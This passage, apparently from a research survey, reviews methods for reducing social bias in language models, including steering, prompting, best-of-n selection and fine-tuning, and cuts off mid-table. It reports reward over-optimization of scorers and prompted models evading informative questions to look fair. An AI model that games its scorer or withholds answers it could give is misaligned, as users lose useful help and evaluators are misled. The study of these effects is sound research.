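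Comparing how similar two steering directions are is a common shortcut for predicting their effects, but even the best version explained at most 23% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' data. It can't do much better, because the similarity score is the same whichever direction is used for steering, while the side effects can differ. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

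Their own forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered text. They fit a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the layer where steering happens, and a probe rⱼ that reads behavior j from the later activations. The predicted effect of direction vᵢ on behavior j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The forecast correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases among the tenth of side effects it ranked as largest. Always guessing the more common outcome was right in 50% to 58%. The forecast was worse at predicting the size of the change. How easily each behavior had shifted under other steering directions predicted size better, but finding that out requires steering the model and measuring the results.

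A developer could use such a forecast to decide what to test before deploying a debiasing vector, but not to replace testing, because it gets the direction wrong for roughly a quarter of the effects it flags and is trained on a language model's scores. A second language model agreed closely with those scores, but human raters reproduced their ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviors checked.

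Steered models also need to be tested under unusual conditions. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering preserved fluency, benchmark scores and performance on questions without a document. But it made the models more likely to answer wrongly when the document was irrelevant or misleading. A debiased model could similarly pass BBQ and MMLU but ignore relevant information about a person when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way.

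## Do instructions and choosing among several drafts avoid the trade-off?

Instructions and best-of-n selection usually keep text fluent because the model writes every draft as it normally would, without reweighting single words or pushing activations to values it rarely produces. But both methods change which texts reach the reader, and their drawbacks tend to be ones that perplexity doesn't measure. The model may avoid answering, write blander text, give less varied answers or take on the biases of whatever model scores its drafts.

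An instruction changes only the model's input, and the answer is still a likely continuation of that input. But nothing limits how far an instruction can move the output distribution. For example, "Answer in French" produces fluent text that has almost nothing in common with the original output.

### How much bias survives an instruction

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested debiasing prompts on models from 2023 and 2024. Each test sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to choose which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The bias score is the average size of these differences, so zero is ideal.

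| Prompt | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Falcon, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 9.9% | 28.2% |
| Instruction to be fair | 25.8% | 11.8% | 29.7% |
| Self-correction (answer, then remove any bias) | 29.6% | 10.6% | 29.6% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Counter-stereotypes, such as "most flutists are men" | 9.3% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

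(The table leaves out a fourth model, Mistral 7B, because its published baseline repeats the figures for the smaller Llama exactly, which is probably a copying error.)

The plain instruction and self-correction lowered bias by at most two points and often raised it slightly. Placeholders reduced bias in all three models, though Falcon was still quite biased. Counter-stereotypes nearly doubled the bias of the larger Llama, which started to favor the reversed stereotypes.

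GPT-4 rated the fluency and coherence of the answers at 4.74 out of 5 without debiasing. The rating was 4.60 with placeholders, 4.53 with counter-stereotypes, and 4.31 with counter-stereotypes that said "all" instead of "most". Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that debiasing had no significant effect on fluency, since every score stayed within 0.5 of the baseline. But this is weak evidence about writing, because the answers were choices in a multiple-choice test.

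Accuracy fell more. On a shortened version of BBQ, placeholders cut the smaller Llama's accuracy on questions about physical appearance from 76.5% to 59.4%. A self-correction prompt that assigned the model a role cut its accuracy on questions about sexual orientation from 92.1% to 53.6%.

### Looking fair by not answering

Some of the apparent gains from instructions come from evasion. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested three older models on the full BBQ and counted each kind of answer separately. These are the results for Mistral 7B with a short debiasing phrase added to the prompt:

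| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score, ambiguous questions | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Correct on ambiguous questions ("unknown") | 35.9% | 90.0% |
| Correct on informative questions | 77.3% | 17.1% |
| "Unknown" on informative questions | 13.4% | 77.1% |

The bias score looks nearly perfect, but the model has mostly stopped using the information it is given. BBQ's score doesn't reflect this loss because it excludes "unknown" answers to questions that provide enough information to answer them.

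The phrase also reduced stereotyping when Mistral could not evade by answering "unknown". After Yang, Zhan and colleagues removed that option, the phrase shifted Mistral's answers to ambiguous questions from 57% stereotypical and 42% anti-stereotypical to 47% and 46%. But the model's accuracy on informative questions still fell, from 87.8% to 66.4%.

Models may become evasive because they recognize bias poorly. When asked whether answers were biased, Llama 2 7B labeled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. In an earlier test, *DUnE* (2023), the same model refused nearly every question about bias, so its bias score was close to zero. Flan-T5-Base, a small model from Google, gave more biased answers when the prompt explained why avoiding bias matters.

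### Best-of-n, step by step

Best-of-n selection draws n texts independently for the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring text. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than text x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, the probability of returning x is

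pₙ(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draft scores higher than x, and the second removes the cases in which x was not among the drafts. F(x) − F⁻(x) is the original probability p₀(x), so pₙ(x) ≤ n p₀(x). Selection can therefore make a text at most n times as likely. If the model garbles one draft in 10,000, best-of-16 returns a garbled text at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the scorer ranks garbled text highest. DExperts has no comparable limit on how much it can raise a word's probability.

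The KL cost follows from the drafts' ranks. Give each draft a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The percentiles of ordinary drafts are spread evenly, while the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the selected and original texts, though many papers treated it as the exact value. The bound is nearly exact when the same draft rarely comes up twice. If no text has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

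| | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 1.84 nats |
| Share of texts that a ban with the same KL cost would keep | 53% | 16% |
| Upper bound per token, for a text of 100 tokens | 0.006 nats | 0.018 nats |

The last row helps explain why fluency measures barely react. However, selection can still do harm when the KL divergence is small. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, and the scorer always prefers one of them. Suppose one is a reply in African-American English and the other is the same reply in standard English, which reward models often score higher, as Mire and colleagues found. The dialect reply is then selected only if every draft is in dialect, which happens one time in 16 with four drafts and one time in 65,536 with sixteen. Yet the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69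 nats.

Selection can also widen relative differences between groups. Suppose again that 20% of texts about group A and 40% of texts about group B are negative, and that a perfect scorer picks the best of four drafts. The rates fall to 0.16% and 2.56%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.4, but texts about group B go from being twice as likely to be negative as texts about group A to being 16 times as likely.

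### When the scorer is imperfect

A scorer with a graded scale continues to discriminate after every draft is fair, and returns whichever text it rates as fairest of all. If its highest scores go to the wrong kind of text, drawing more drafts eventually makes the output worse. Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts are fair and useful, 79% are biased, and 1% are empty platitudes that the scorer mistakenly puts first:

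| Number of drafts | Fair and useful | Biased | Platitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 16 | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% |

The average score rises steadily down the table, while the share of useful texts rises and then falls. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the decline is inevitable under certain conditions and offers a way to choose how strongly to select. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observed the same rise and fall with standard best-of-n. It links the problem to drafts unlike those the scoring model was trained on, and with its more cautious scoring, results kept improving as n grew. Another remedy, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), provably removes reward hacking but may be too conservative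 in practice. All three papers study reward models in general, not social bias.

### BiasFilter

*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects among candidate texts while the model is still writing. It generates up to 512 tokens in segments of 128. After each segment, a reward model scores up to eight candidates, and the method continues the best four. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring text.

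To train the reward model, they had GPT-4 rate 30,000 answers from five models for bias. They paired the least and most biased answers to each prompt, and human annotators checked the pairs. The reward for a partial text is

r = Σₖ wₖ ln [ π(yₖ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₖ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the prompt, π is a model trained to prefer the fairer answers, and π_ref is the same model before that training. The weight wₖ is one divided by the length of the text at that point, so early tokens count most. The first of the four segments carries about 80% of the total weight.

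The table shows results for texts that continue a prompt about a social group. GPT-4 scored bias from 0 to 99, and the bias figures are averages over age, gender, race and religion. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, so higher values mean less repetition.

| Model | Bias | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.5 → 10.5 | 6.0 → 5.5 | 0.31 → 0.33 |
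| Llama 2, 7 billion | 13.0 → 8.9 | 11.0 → 7.9 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 22.3 → 16.8 | 6.0 → 8.5 | 0.35 → 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 20.0 → 15.9 | 9.7 → 9.2 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.2 → 18.2 | 11.2 → 9.6 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 → 10.4 | 12.8 → 10.2 | 0.45 → 0.46 |

Bias fell for every model, and perplexity rose only for Mistral. This is one of the best combinations of bias and fluency in the literature, but GPT-4 both chose the training examples and graded the results, so some of the gain may be specific to how GPT-4 scores text. Regard, a more independent measure, also improved in nearly every comparison. With self-correction, in which Llama 3 first explained the biased assumptions in a text and then continued it, the bias score fell from 16.5 to 14.9, but average regard worsened from 0.42 to 0.24.

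The published examples show that filtering can make a response less useful, which neither perplexity nor Distinct-2 measures. A user asks Qwen for three possible reasons, innate or external, why people often associate women with sewing. The unfiltered answer claims that women have been "less capable in technical or industrial fields". The filtered answer argues that work should depend on individual ability, but never gives three reasons. In another example, a character who has just expressed dislike of 50-year-old men then talks about "learning not to make assumptions based on age". This is fluent and inoffensive, but would not help a novelist who wanted a prejudiced character.

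Selection also works only if at least one draft is acceptable and the scorer can identify it. In a multi-turn test where the answer had to follow a fixed format, 88.5% of Llama 2's dialogues were biased both with and without BiasFilter. On the ordinary continuations, bias generally fell as Cheng and colleagues raised the number of new samples per candidate from 4 to 20. They report only bias for that test, so we can't tell from it whether the texts also became emptier.

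### Choosing one word at a time

Raheem used a process reward model, which scores each step of a text instead of only the finished product. Here the steps were single words, and the scorer was GPT-4o-mini with instructions to rate fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. Four models filled a blank in 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, using three schemes:

- Best-of-n drew eight words and kept the one with the highest combined score.
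- Sequential revision had the judge criticize a word and the model replace it, for up to five rounds or until fairness reached 0.8.
- Constitutional self-audit had the model check its own word against eight written principles and revise it if necessary.

Each cell gives fairness, then fluency. Higher is better for both.

| Model and language | Baseline | Best-of-n | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
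| GPT-4o-mini, English | 0.52, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.77, 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 0.56, 0.96 | 0.52, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.57, 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Urdu | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, English | 0.53, 0.93 | 0.51, 0.94 | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Urdu | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.63, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.71, 0.96 |
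| Qwen 2.5 3B, English | 0.53, 0.84 | 0.51, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.65, 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Urdu | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.84 |

Sequential revision improved fairness the most, and fluency also rose in every row. Best-of-n did little for the three small models. Raheem explains that they kept producing nearly the same word, so the judge had nothing to choose from. That explains the lack of improvement but not the slightly lower fairness in English, which may be noise.

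The results changed when the models wrote 20 words freely and the schemes intervened at every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with revision or self-audit, and its fluency stayed above 0.78. The small models lost much of their fluency, and Llama's fell to 0.14 with best-of-n. Choosing the best of three complete drafts shifts a model's output distribution by at most 0.43 nats, but choosing the best of three at each of 20 words can shift it by up to 8.6. Word-by-word selection therefore loses much of the protection that makes best-of-n attractive. Writing one word per request may itself have hurt the small models, and this test had only ten prompts.

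### Can one judge reveal a trade-off?

GPT-4o-mini both guided the schemes and graded their results, so the high fluency scores are less informative than they look. Sequential revision replaces a word only if GPT-4o-mini gives the new one a higher combined score, so that score can't fall if the model scores consistently. Revision also continues until the model's fairness rating reaches 0.8 or the rounds run out, which largely explains why the final averages are close to 0.9.

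Random errors in the judge's ratings make this worse. If eight words are equally good and each rating has a random error of 0.1, the winner's rating will be about 0.14 too high on average. Rating the winner again removes this overestimate, but not the effect of the judge's systematic preferences. If the judge rates words as more natural because they are fairer, both scores rise together, even if a human reader wouldn't find the words more natural.

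A single judge can still detect a large loss, such as Llama's 0.14. It also detected a smaller one in an earlier GPT-3.5 experiment by the same researcher, reported in *Mitigating Social Bias in English and Urdu Language Models* (Khan, 2025). In Urdu, sequential revision scored slightly higher than best-of-n on fairness (0.975 compared with 0.96) but much lower on fluency (0.88 compared with 0.98), because repeated criticism led to overly generic words. A loss found by one judge is therefore worth taking seriously, but a finding of no loss is worth checking with human readers or a separate scoring model.

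A judge that rates one text at a time cannot detect a gap between groups. One of the free-writing prompts describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. The unmodified model continued with "him", and the judge rated the text 0.30 for fairness. Sequential revision changed this to "her", and the judge rated the revised text 1.00. If the method did this every time, all the model's surgeons would be women, and the judge would still rate each text 1.00. An even split between men and women requires a target for the whole output distribution, as in Khalifa and colleagues' method.

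### Adapting the model while it writes a story

Test-time adaptation makes small, temporary changes to a model during generation. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, which writes stories in four segments of 128 tokens. Three toxicity classifiers score each segment. If their average score is above a threshold, the method adjusts a small set of added weights to make a few safe example texts more probable before the story continues. It takes smaller steps for weights that strongly affect the output, and undoes all changes before the next prompt. The stored model stays the same, so this is another borderline case of inference-time debiasing.

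The evaluation used 300 prompts with high toxicity scores from RealToxicityPrompts. The bias score is the average of three other classifiers' scores, and perplexity is measured with GPT-2.

| System | Bias score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unmodified | 0.452 | 13.5 |
| Self-correcting version | 0.437 | 22.1 |
| Adaptation, standard setting | 0.443 | 13.1 |
| Adaptation, lower threshold and gentler updates | 0.437 | 13.9 |

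Adaptation and self-correction reached the same bias score, 0.437, but adaptation was clearly more fluent, with a perplexity 37% lower. Neither method reduced bias much. The drop from 0.452 is small compared with the standard deviation between stories, about 0.18, and could easily be chance. In a human test with 20 stories per system, annotators judged three of the unmodified model's stories to be biased, three of the self-correcting version's and two of the adapted model's.

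Self-correction helped slightly on toxic prompts but increased bias on ordinary story prompts, where its bias score was 0.395, compared with 0.289 for the unmodified model. It can therefore make outputs more biased when there was little bias to correct.

A bias score can fall for the wrong reason, as two continuations printed by Shen and colleagues show. The adapted model and the original each continue a prompt about an "alpha-nerd" who has inherited a bully's habit of belittling people. One continuation turns into a puzzle about how many people in a group share a topic, and the other into an analysis of the prompt. The toxicity score falls from about 0.7 to below 0.3 in both, largely because the story has disappeared.

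### Measuring lost variety

BiasFilter's Distinct-2 scores stayed about the same or improved, but they don't establish that selection preserves variety. Distinct-2 only counts repeated word pairs, and with one text per prompt, it can't measure whether the model would give almost the same answer if asked again.

Best-of-n should reduce this second kind of variety. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely ways to continue a story, so two independent requests produce the same continuation 1% of the time. If the method instead returns the draft that a scorer ranks highest, the rate rises to about 2.3% with four drafts and about 8% with 16, even though every continuation is as fluent as before.

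Detecting a loss of variety requires many outputs per prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which studies whether training models to follow instructions makes their writing less varied, uses 50 human stories for each of 53 story prompts as a reference. A debiasing study could generate 50 texts per prompt with and without its method and compare both sets with the human stories. None of the debiasing experiments in this section report such a comparison.

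## Does reducing one bias raise others, and is training any better?

Most debiasing experiments measure only the targeted bias. A method that targets gender bias can also change how a model treats race, religion or age, and a gender test will miss this spillover. Debiasing through training has spillover too, although it also reduced untargeted biases in some models. Few studies have compared training with inference-time debiasing on the same models, and their results depend heavily on what they measured.

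### An audit of 160 interventions

Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. On each model, each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for a total of 160 interventions. They scored every intervention on all four of these StereoSet dimensions, giving 160 evaluations of the targeted bias and 480 of spillover to the other three.

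Three of the methods leave the weights alone. Single-layer projection removes a bias direction v, scaled to length one, from the activation h at the second-to-last layer:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The gender direction comes from differences in activations between pairs such as "He is" and "She is". Multi-layer projection does the same at the last five layers. Prompting puts an instruction and some examples of unbiased statements before the text.

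The fourth method, BiasEdit, changes the weights of one layer. Small helper networks learn to produce an update that makes the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions equally probable. A second term in their training objective is meant to preserve the model's language ability.

The targeted ICAT score improved significantly in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%). Untargeted scores worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 spillover evaluations (31.5%). If these declines were spread randomly across the interventions, about two thirds of the interventions would have harmed at least one untargeted dimension. The true share is probably lower, because an intervention that damages a model's language ability tends to lower several scores at once.

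The two percentages are not direct counterparts. Chand and colleagues don't report how often untargeted scores improved significantly, so we can't tell from the percentages whether spillover is mostly harmful. Their averages suggest harm. Targeting race lowered ICAT by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on profession, and targeting profession lowered it by 3.16 on profession.

### How often the methods worked

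| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompting | 45% |
| Multi-layer projection | 42.5% |
| Single-layer projection | 35% |

An intervention that moved scores at random would lower about half of them, so none of the three frozen-weight methods did better than chance. The audit mostly measures the side effects of interventions that didn't work, which makes it weaker evidence about inference-time debiasing in general than its size suggests.

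The projections may have failed partly because Chand and colleagues computed each direction at the final layer but removed it at earlier ones, where the same direction may represent something else. Another possible reason is that they used full strength everywhere, whereas Siddique and colleagues used validation questions to choose their steering strength.

BiasEdit's success rate also calls for some caution, because its helper networks trained on StereoSet examples and the test resembled that training data. Any fall in the stereotype score counted as a success, even one from 52 to 40, which would leave the model further from the ideal of 50. BiasEdit also had by far the widest spread of outcomes. It produced the three largest reductions in untargeted stereotyping, but in one of those runs the language modeling score fell by more than 20%.

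### Seventy-eight religion items and a combined score

A lower ICAT on an untargeted dimension doesn't necessarily mean more bias there. Suppose a model has a language modeling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 on religion, which gives an ICAT of 72. If an intervention against gender bias cuts the language modeling score to 85 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, ICAT falls to 68. This would count as spillover in the audit, although the model's preference for religious stereotypes hasn't changed. Language modeling scores did fall in seven of the ten models, generally most in the smaller ones.

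Some evidence suggests that reducing one bias can raise others. When Chand and colleagues plotted stereotype scores alone, they found a dense cluster of interventions that lowered the targeted score and raised untargeted ones. They don't say how many interventions the cluster contains.

Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in ways closely tied to the other dimensions, but they also point out that it had few test items. There were 78, compared with 242 for gender, 827 for profession and 976 for race. If one religion item switches from the anti-stereotype to the stereotype, the stereotype score rises by 1.3 points, and a model with a language modeling score of 90 loses 2.3 points of ICAT. The same switch in one race item lowers ICAT by 0.2 points. One would expect extreme results in both directions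 from so small a sample.

Critics have found spelling and grammar errors in StereoSet, as well as "stereotypes" that are harmless or unclear. The ten models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Are different biases entangled?

Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to entanglement, meaning that a model stores gender, race, religion and profession as overlapping concepts because its training text links them. Removing the gender direction, or steering along it, would then also shift the activation along the religion direction. That could make the model's treatment of religion better or worse, depending on where the activation started. So entanglement predicts that biases will change together, but not that the untargeted ones will get worse.

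Other evidence fits this weaker prediction. When Anthropic steered the gender feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, gender bias and age bias rose together. However, even one kind of bias may not have a single representation. In *Breaking Down Bias*, pruning (removing selected parts of a network) reduced racial bias in financial decisions, but the effect carried over poorly to commercial transactions. The paper concludes that models represent racial bias only partly as a general concept and that the rest depends on context.

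An intervention could also lower every score by disturbing the whole model, whether or not the biases share any features. Removing a random direction of the same size, a control like the one Ong and colleagues used for steering, would help separate this explanation from entanglement. Chand and colleagues did not run such a control or compare the angles between their four bias directions, so their entanglement explanation is plausible but untested.

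Instructions can also affect groups unevenly. Sivakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to remove bias from its first answer and measured how strongly its existing biases carried over into the new answer. Carry-over fell for nationality and physical appearance, stayed about the same for age, religion and socioeconomic status, and rose for sexual orientation.

### Training against gender bias alone

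Training could in principle avoid some of this, because it can adjust many weights at once instead of removing one direction. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested it on three models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion weights. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

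L = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors the chosen answer more strongly than the original did. The constant β, set to 0.1, affects how far the model tends to move from the original.

The training data came from 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions, each turned into two pairs. The test covered held-out gender questions and all of BBQ's questions on other attributes. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of context rose significantly for most attributes. But accuracy fell significantly in all three models on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, where the right answer is "unknown". It also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

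Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on part of a test falls. If accuracy rises by 20 points on the informative half and falls by 8 on the ambiguous half, the average still rises by 6.

The format of the training pairs may explain part of the decline. For an informative question, one pair rewards the model for choosing the correct person over "unknown". The model may have learned to name people more readily, and to answer "unknown" only on ambiguous questions that resemble the gender questions it saw in training. Lower accuracy doesn't show that the model's answers became more stereotypical, because naming the person who goes against the stereotype also counts as an error.

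### When the untargeted biases improve

Xu, He and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about the same technique in *BiasFreeBench*. They found that DPO on gender data alone reduced other biases about as well as DPO on data for every kind of bias. They trained on StereoSet and tested on ambiguous BBQ questions. However, their score counts both "unknown" and anti-stereotypical answers as free of bias.

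This difference in scoring could explain why the studies disagree. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions about appearance before and after training:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Accuracy | Bias-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 32 | 8 | 60% | 68% |
| After | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75% |

Paraschou and colleagues would report a loss of ten points, and Xu and colleagues would report a gain of seven. Both results would be correct, because the model in this example stereotypes less often but makes more unfounded guesses about people.

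Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, also found favorable spillover. Their method, HEIMAT, generates sets of n prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then trains the model to make the same predictions for all of them. If pᵢ is the next-word distribution for prompt i and p̄ is the average of the n distributions, the training loss is

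L = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Training on gender and race also changed scores for several other categories on CrowS-Pairs, including religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. Lan and colleagues describe these changes as improvements. BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, where 50 is ideal. The score for TinyBERT, a smaller model, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which indicates a slight bias toward anti-stereotypes.

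Scores close to 50 in every category could also mean that debiasing damaged the model. CrowS-Pairs has no unrelated sentences to test language ability, so a model that chose at random would score about 50, the ideal result. Lan and colleagues report that performance on language-understanding tasks held up, which makes severe damage unlikely.

They also compared HEIMAT with older methods on Llama 2. These are stereotype scores:

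| Method | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 58.3 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Self-Debias | 54.9 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| HEIMAT | 54.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 53.2 |

Counterfactual data augmentation, a training method, lowered both gender scores but raised both race scores by about four points. Self-Debias, which works during generation, did better on all four measures, and HEIMAT did best. Whether a method changes the model's weights therefore doesn't determine how well it reduces bias.

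### Making counterfactual text more natural

Counterfactual data augmentation trains a model on copies of sentences with the group words swapped. A mechanical swap can produce sentences whose details no longer fit the person described, as when "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth". Training on many such sentences moves the model's word statistics away from natural text, which is one reason the method can reduce language ability.

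Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. After swapping the gender words, they had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context. They then discarded the sentences whose meaning was most uncertain for the model to be debiased. To measure this uncertainty, they sampled several rephrasings of each sentence and grouped them by meaning. The more widely the rephrasings were spread across different meanings, the higher the uncertainty. In one setting they dropped the most uncertain 30% of sentences.

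Across five small models, including GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the richer sentences reduced gender bias more than plain swaps did and preserved language modeling ability. This suggests that some of the damage from counterfactual training comes from poor sentences and can be avoided. Parihar and colleagues tested only gender, so their results can't show whether better sentences also keep other biases from rising.

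### Unlearning stereotypes

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, which combines three training objectives. One makes stereotypical sentences less probable, another makes anti-stereotypical sentences more probable, and the third penalizes KL divergence from the original model on unrelated text. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50, the method swaps the two sets of sentences for that bias to keep the model from becoming biased in the opposite direction.

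Liu and colleagues compared it with two other methods that change the weights and two that work during generation. One of these methods, CAFIE, compares the model's predictions for different groups and adjusts the word probabilities. Each cell gives the overall stereotype score on StereoSet, then the change in the language modeling score. In the first row, the second number is the original language modeling score.

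| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7, 92.2 | 65.2, 92.3 | 67.7, 94.1 |
| Self-Debias (generation) | 59.3, −3.3 | 54.5, −33.0 | 57.5, −35.8 |
| CAFIE (generation) | 60.7, −3.1 | 63.9, −5.4 | 64.4, −5.1 |
| Counterfactual data (training) | 54.3, +3.0 | 47.6, +1.7 | 55.2, +4.3 |
| BiasEdit (weight editing) | 53.9, −2.6 | 45.9, −13.6 | 45.2, −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn (training) | 50.8, −0.2 | 49.9, −1.4 | 51.7, −0.4 |

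Training clearly did better in this comparison. BiasUnlearn brought every overall score to within two points of 50 with almost no loss of language modeling ability. Self-Debias left Llama 3 with a language modeling score of 58, not far above the 50 that guessing would give. Loss of language ability could therefore also explain some of Self-Debias's low stereotype scores on Llama 2. But Liu and colleagues used an implementation from 2022, so a poor fit with newer models may have caused some of the loss.

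The test also favored the trained methods, because counterfactual training and BiasUnlearn both used one part of StereoSet for training and another for testing. This is probably why language modeling scores rose after counterfactual training, a rise that Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

BiasUnlearn's results on CrowS-Pairs are better evidence, because it didn't train on that benchmark. Llama 3's stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion, where 50 is unbiased. Counterfactual training lowered the gender score to 40.1, reversing the bias and leaving it about as large as before. BiasUnlearn lowered instruction-tuned Llama 3's quality rating on a conversation test only slightly, from 7.83 to 7.68 out of 10.

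In an ablation, Liu and colleagues removed one safeguard, the objective that favors anti-stereotypical sentences, and the large GPT-2's language modeling score fell from 93.0 to 57.7. Training a model to forget stereotypes without teaching it something in their place evidently also does serious damage to its general language ability.

BiasUnlearn targets gender, profession, race and religion together, so it doesn't settle whether reducing one bias raises others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the model's representations of related biases, such as race and religion, and that training against one also adjusts the other. Targeting all the known biases at once may be a sensible response to this overlap, but it doesn't protect groups missing from the training data.

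### What else training changes

StereoSet's language modeling score only tests whether a model prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* that a model can pass that test and still lose knowledge or give worse answers.

One study compared older training and generation-time methods on GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. A language model graded the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Llama 2 scored 80.4 before debiasing and 79.8 with an instruction to avoid bias. After counterfactual training, it scored 75.5 when the training targeted gender, 43.9 for religion and 39.5 for race. On Phi-2, counterfactual training lowered the score by 5.5 to 9.5 points, instructions by 2.9 and Self-Debias by 0.1.

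Korkmaz and colleagues present this score as a measure of truthfulness, but the judge model they link to appears, from its name, to rate how informative an answer is. The large drops may therefore mean that Llama 2's answers became less informative rather than less truthful. Another measure, word overlap with human reference answers, improved from 0.29 to 0.52 after the training on race, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

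On a harder test of academic knowledge, 76% of GPT-2's subject scores fell, as did 67% of Phi-2's and 57% of Llama 2's. These figures combine training with instructions. Random changes alone would lower about half the scores, so the result for Llama 2 is weak evidence of harm. Training can also suppress harmless language. For example, further training on filtered comments suppressed African-American English.

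### Has anyone compared them fairly?

BiasFreeBench comes closest to a direct comparison of instructions and training. Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of each on the same models. The instructions warned the model about bias, asked it to revise its first answer, had it rewrite the question, or told it to reason step by step. The training methods were fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical answers, DPO, safety-focused reinforcement learning, and a "task vector" method, which trains a copy of the model to be biased and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

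The table gives the average percentage of bias-free responses. FairMT-Bench consists of five-turn conversations with open-ended answers. The reinforcement learning method was not available for Qwen3, a reasoning model from 2025.

| Model | BBQ: none | BBQ: instructions | BBQ: training | FairMT: none | FairMT: instructions | FairMT: training |
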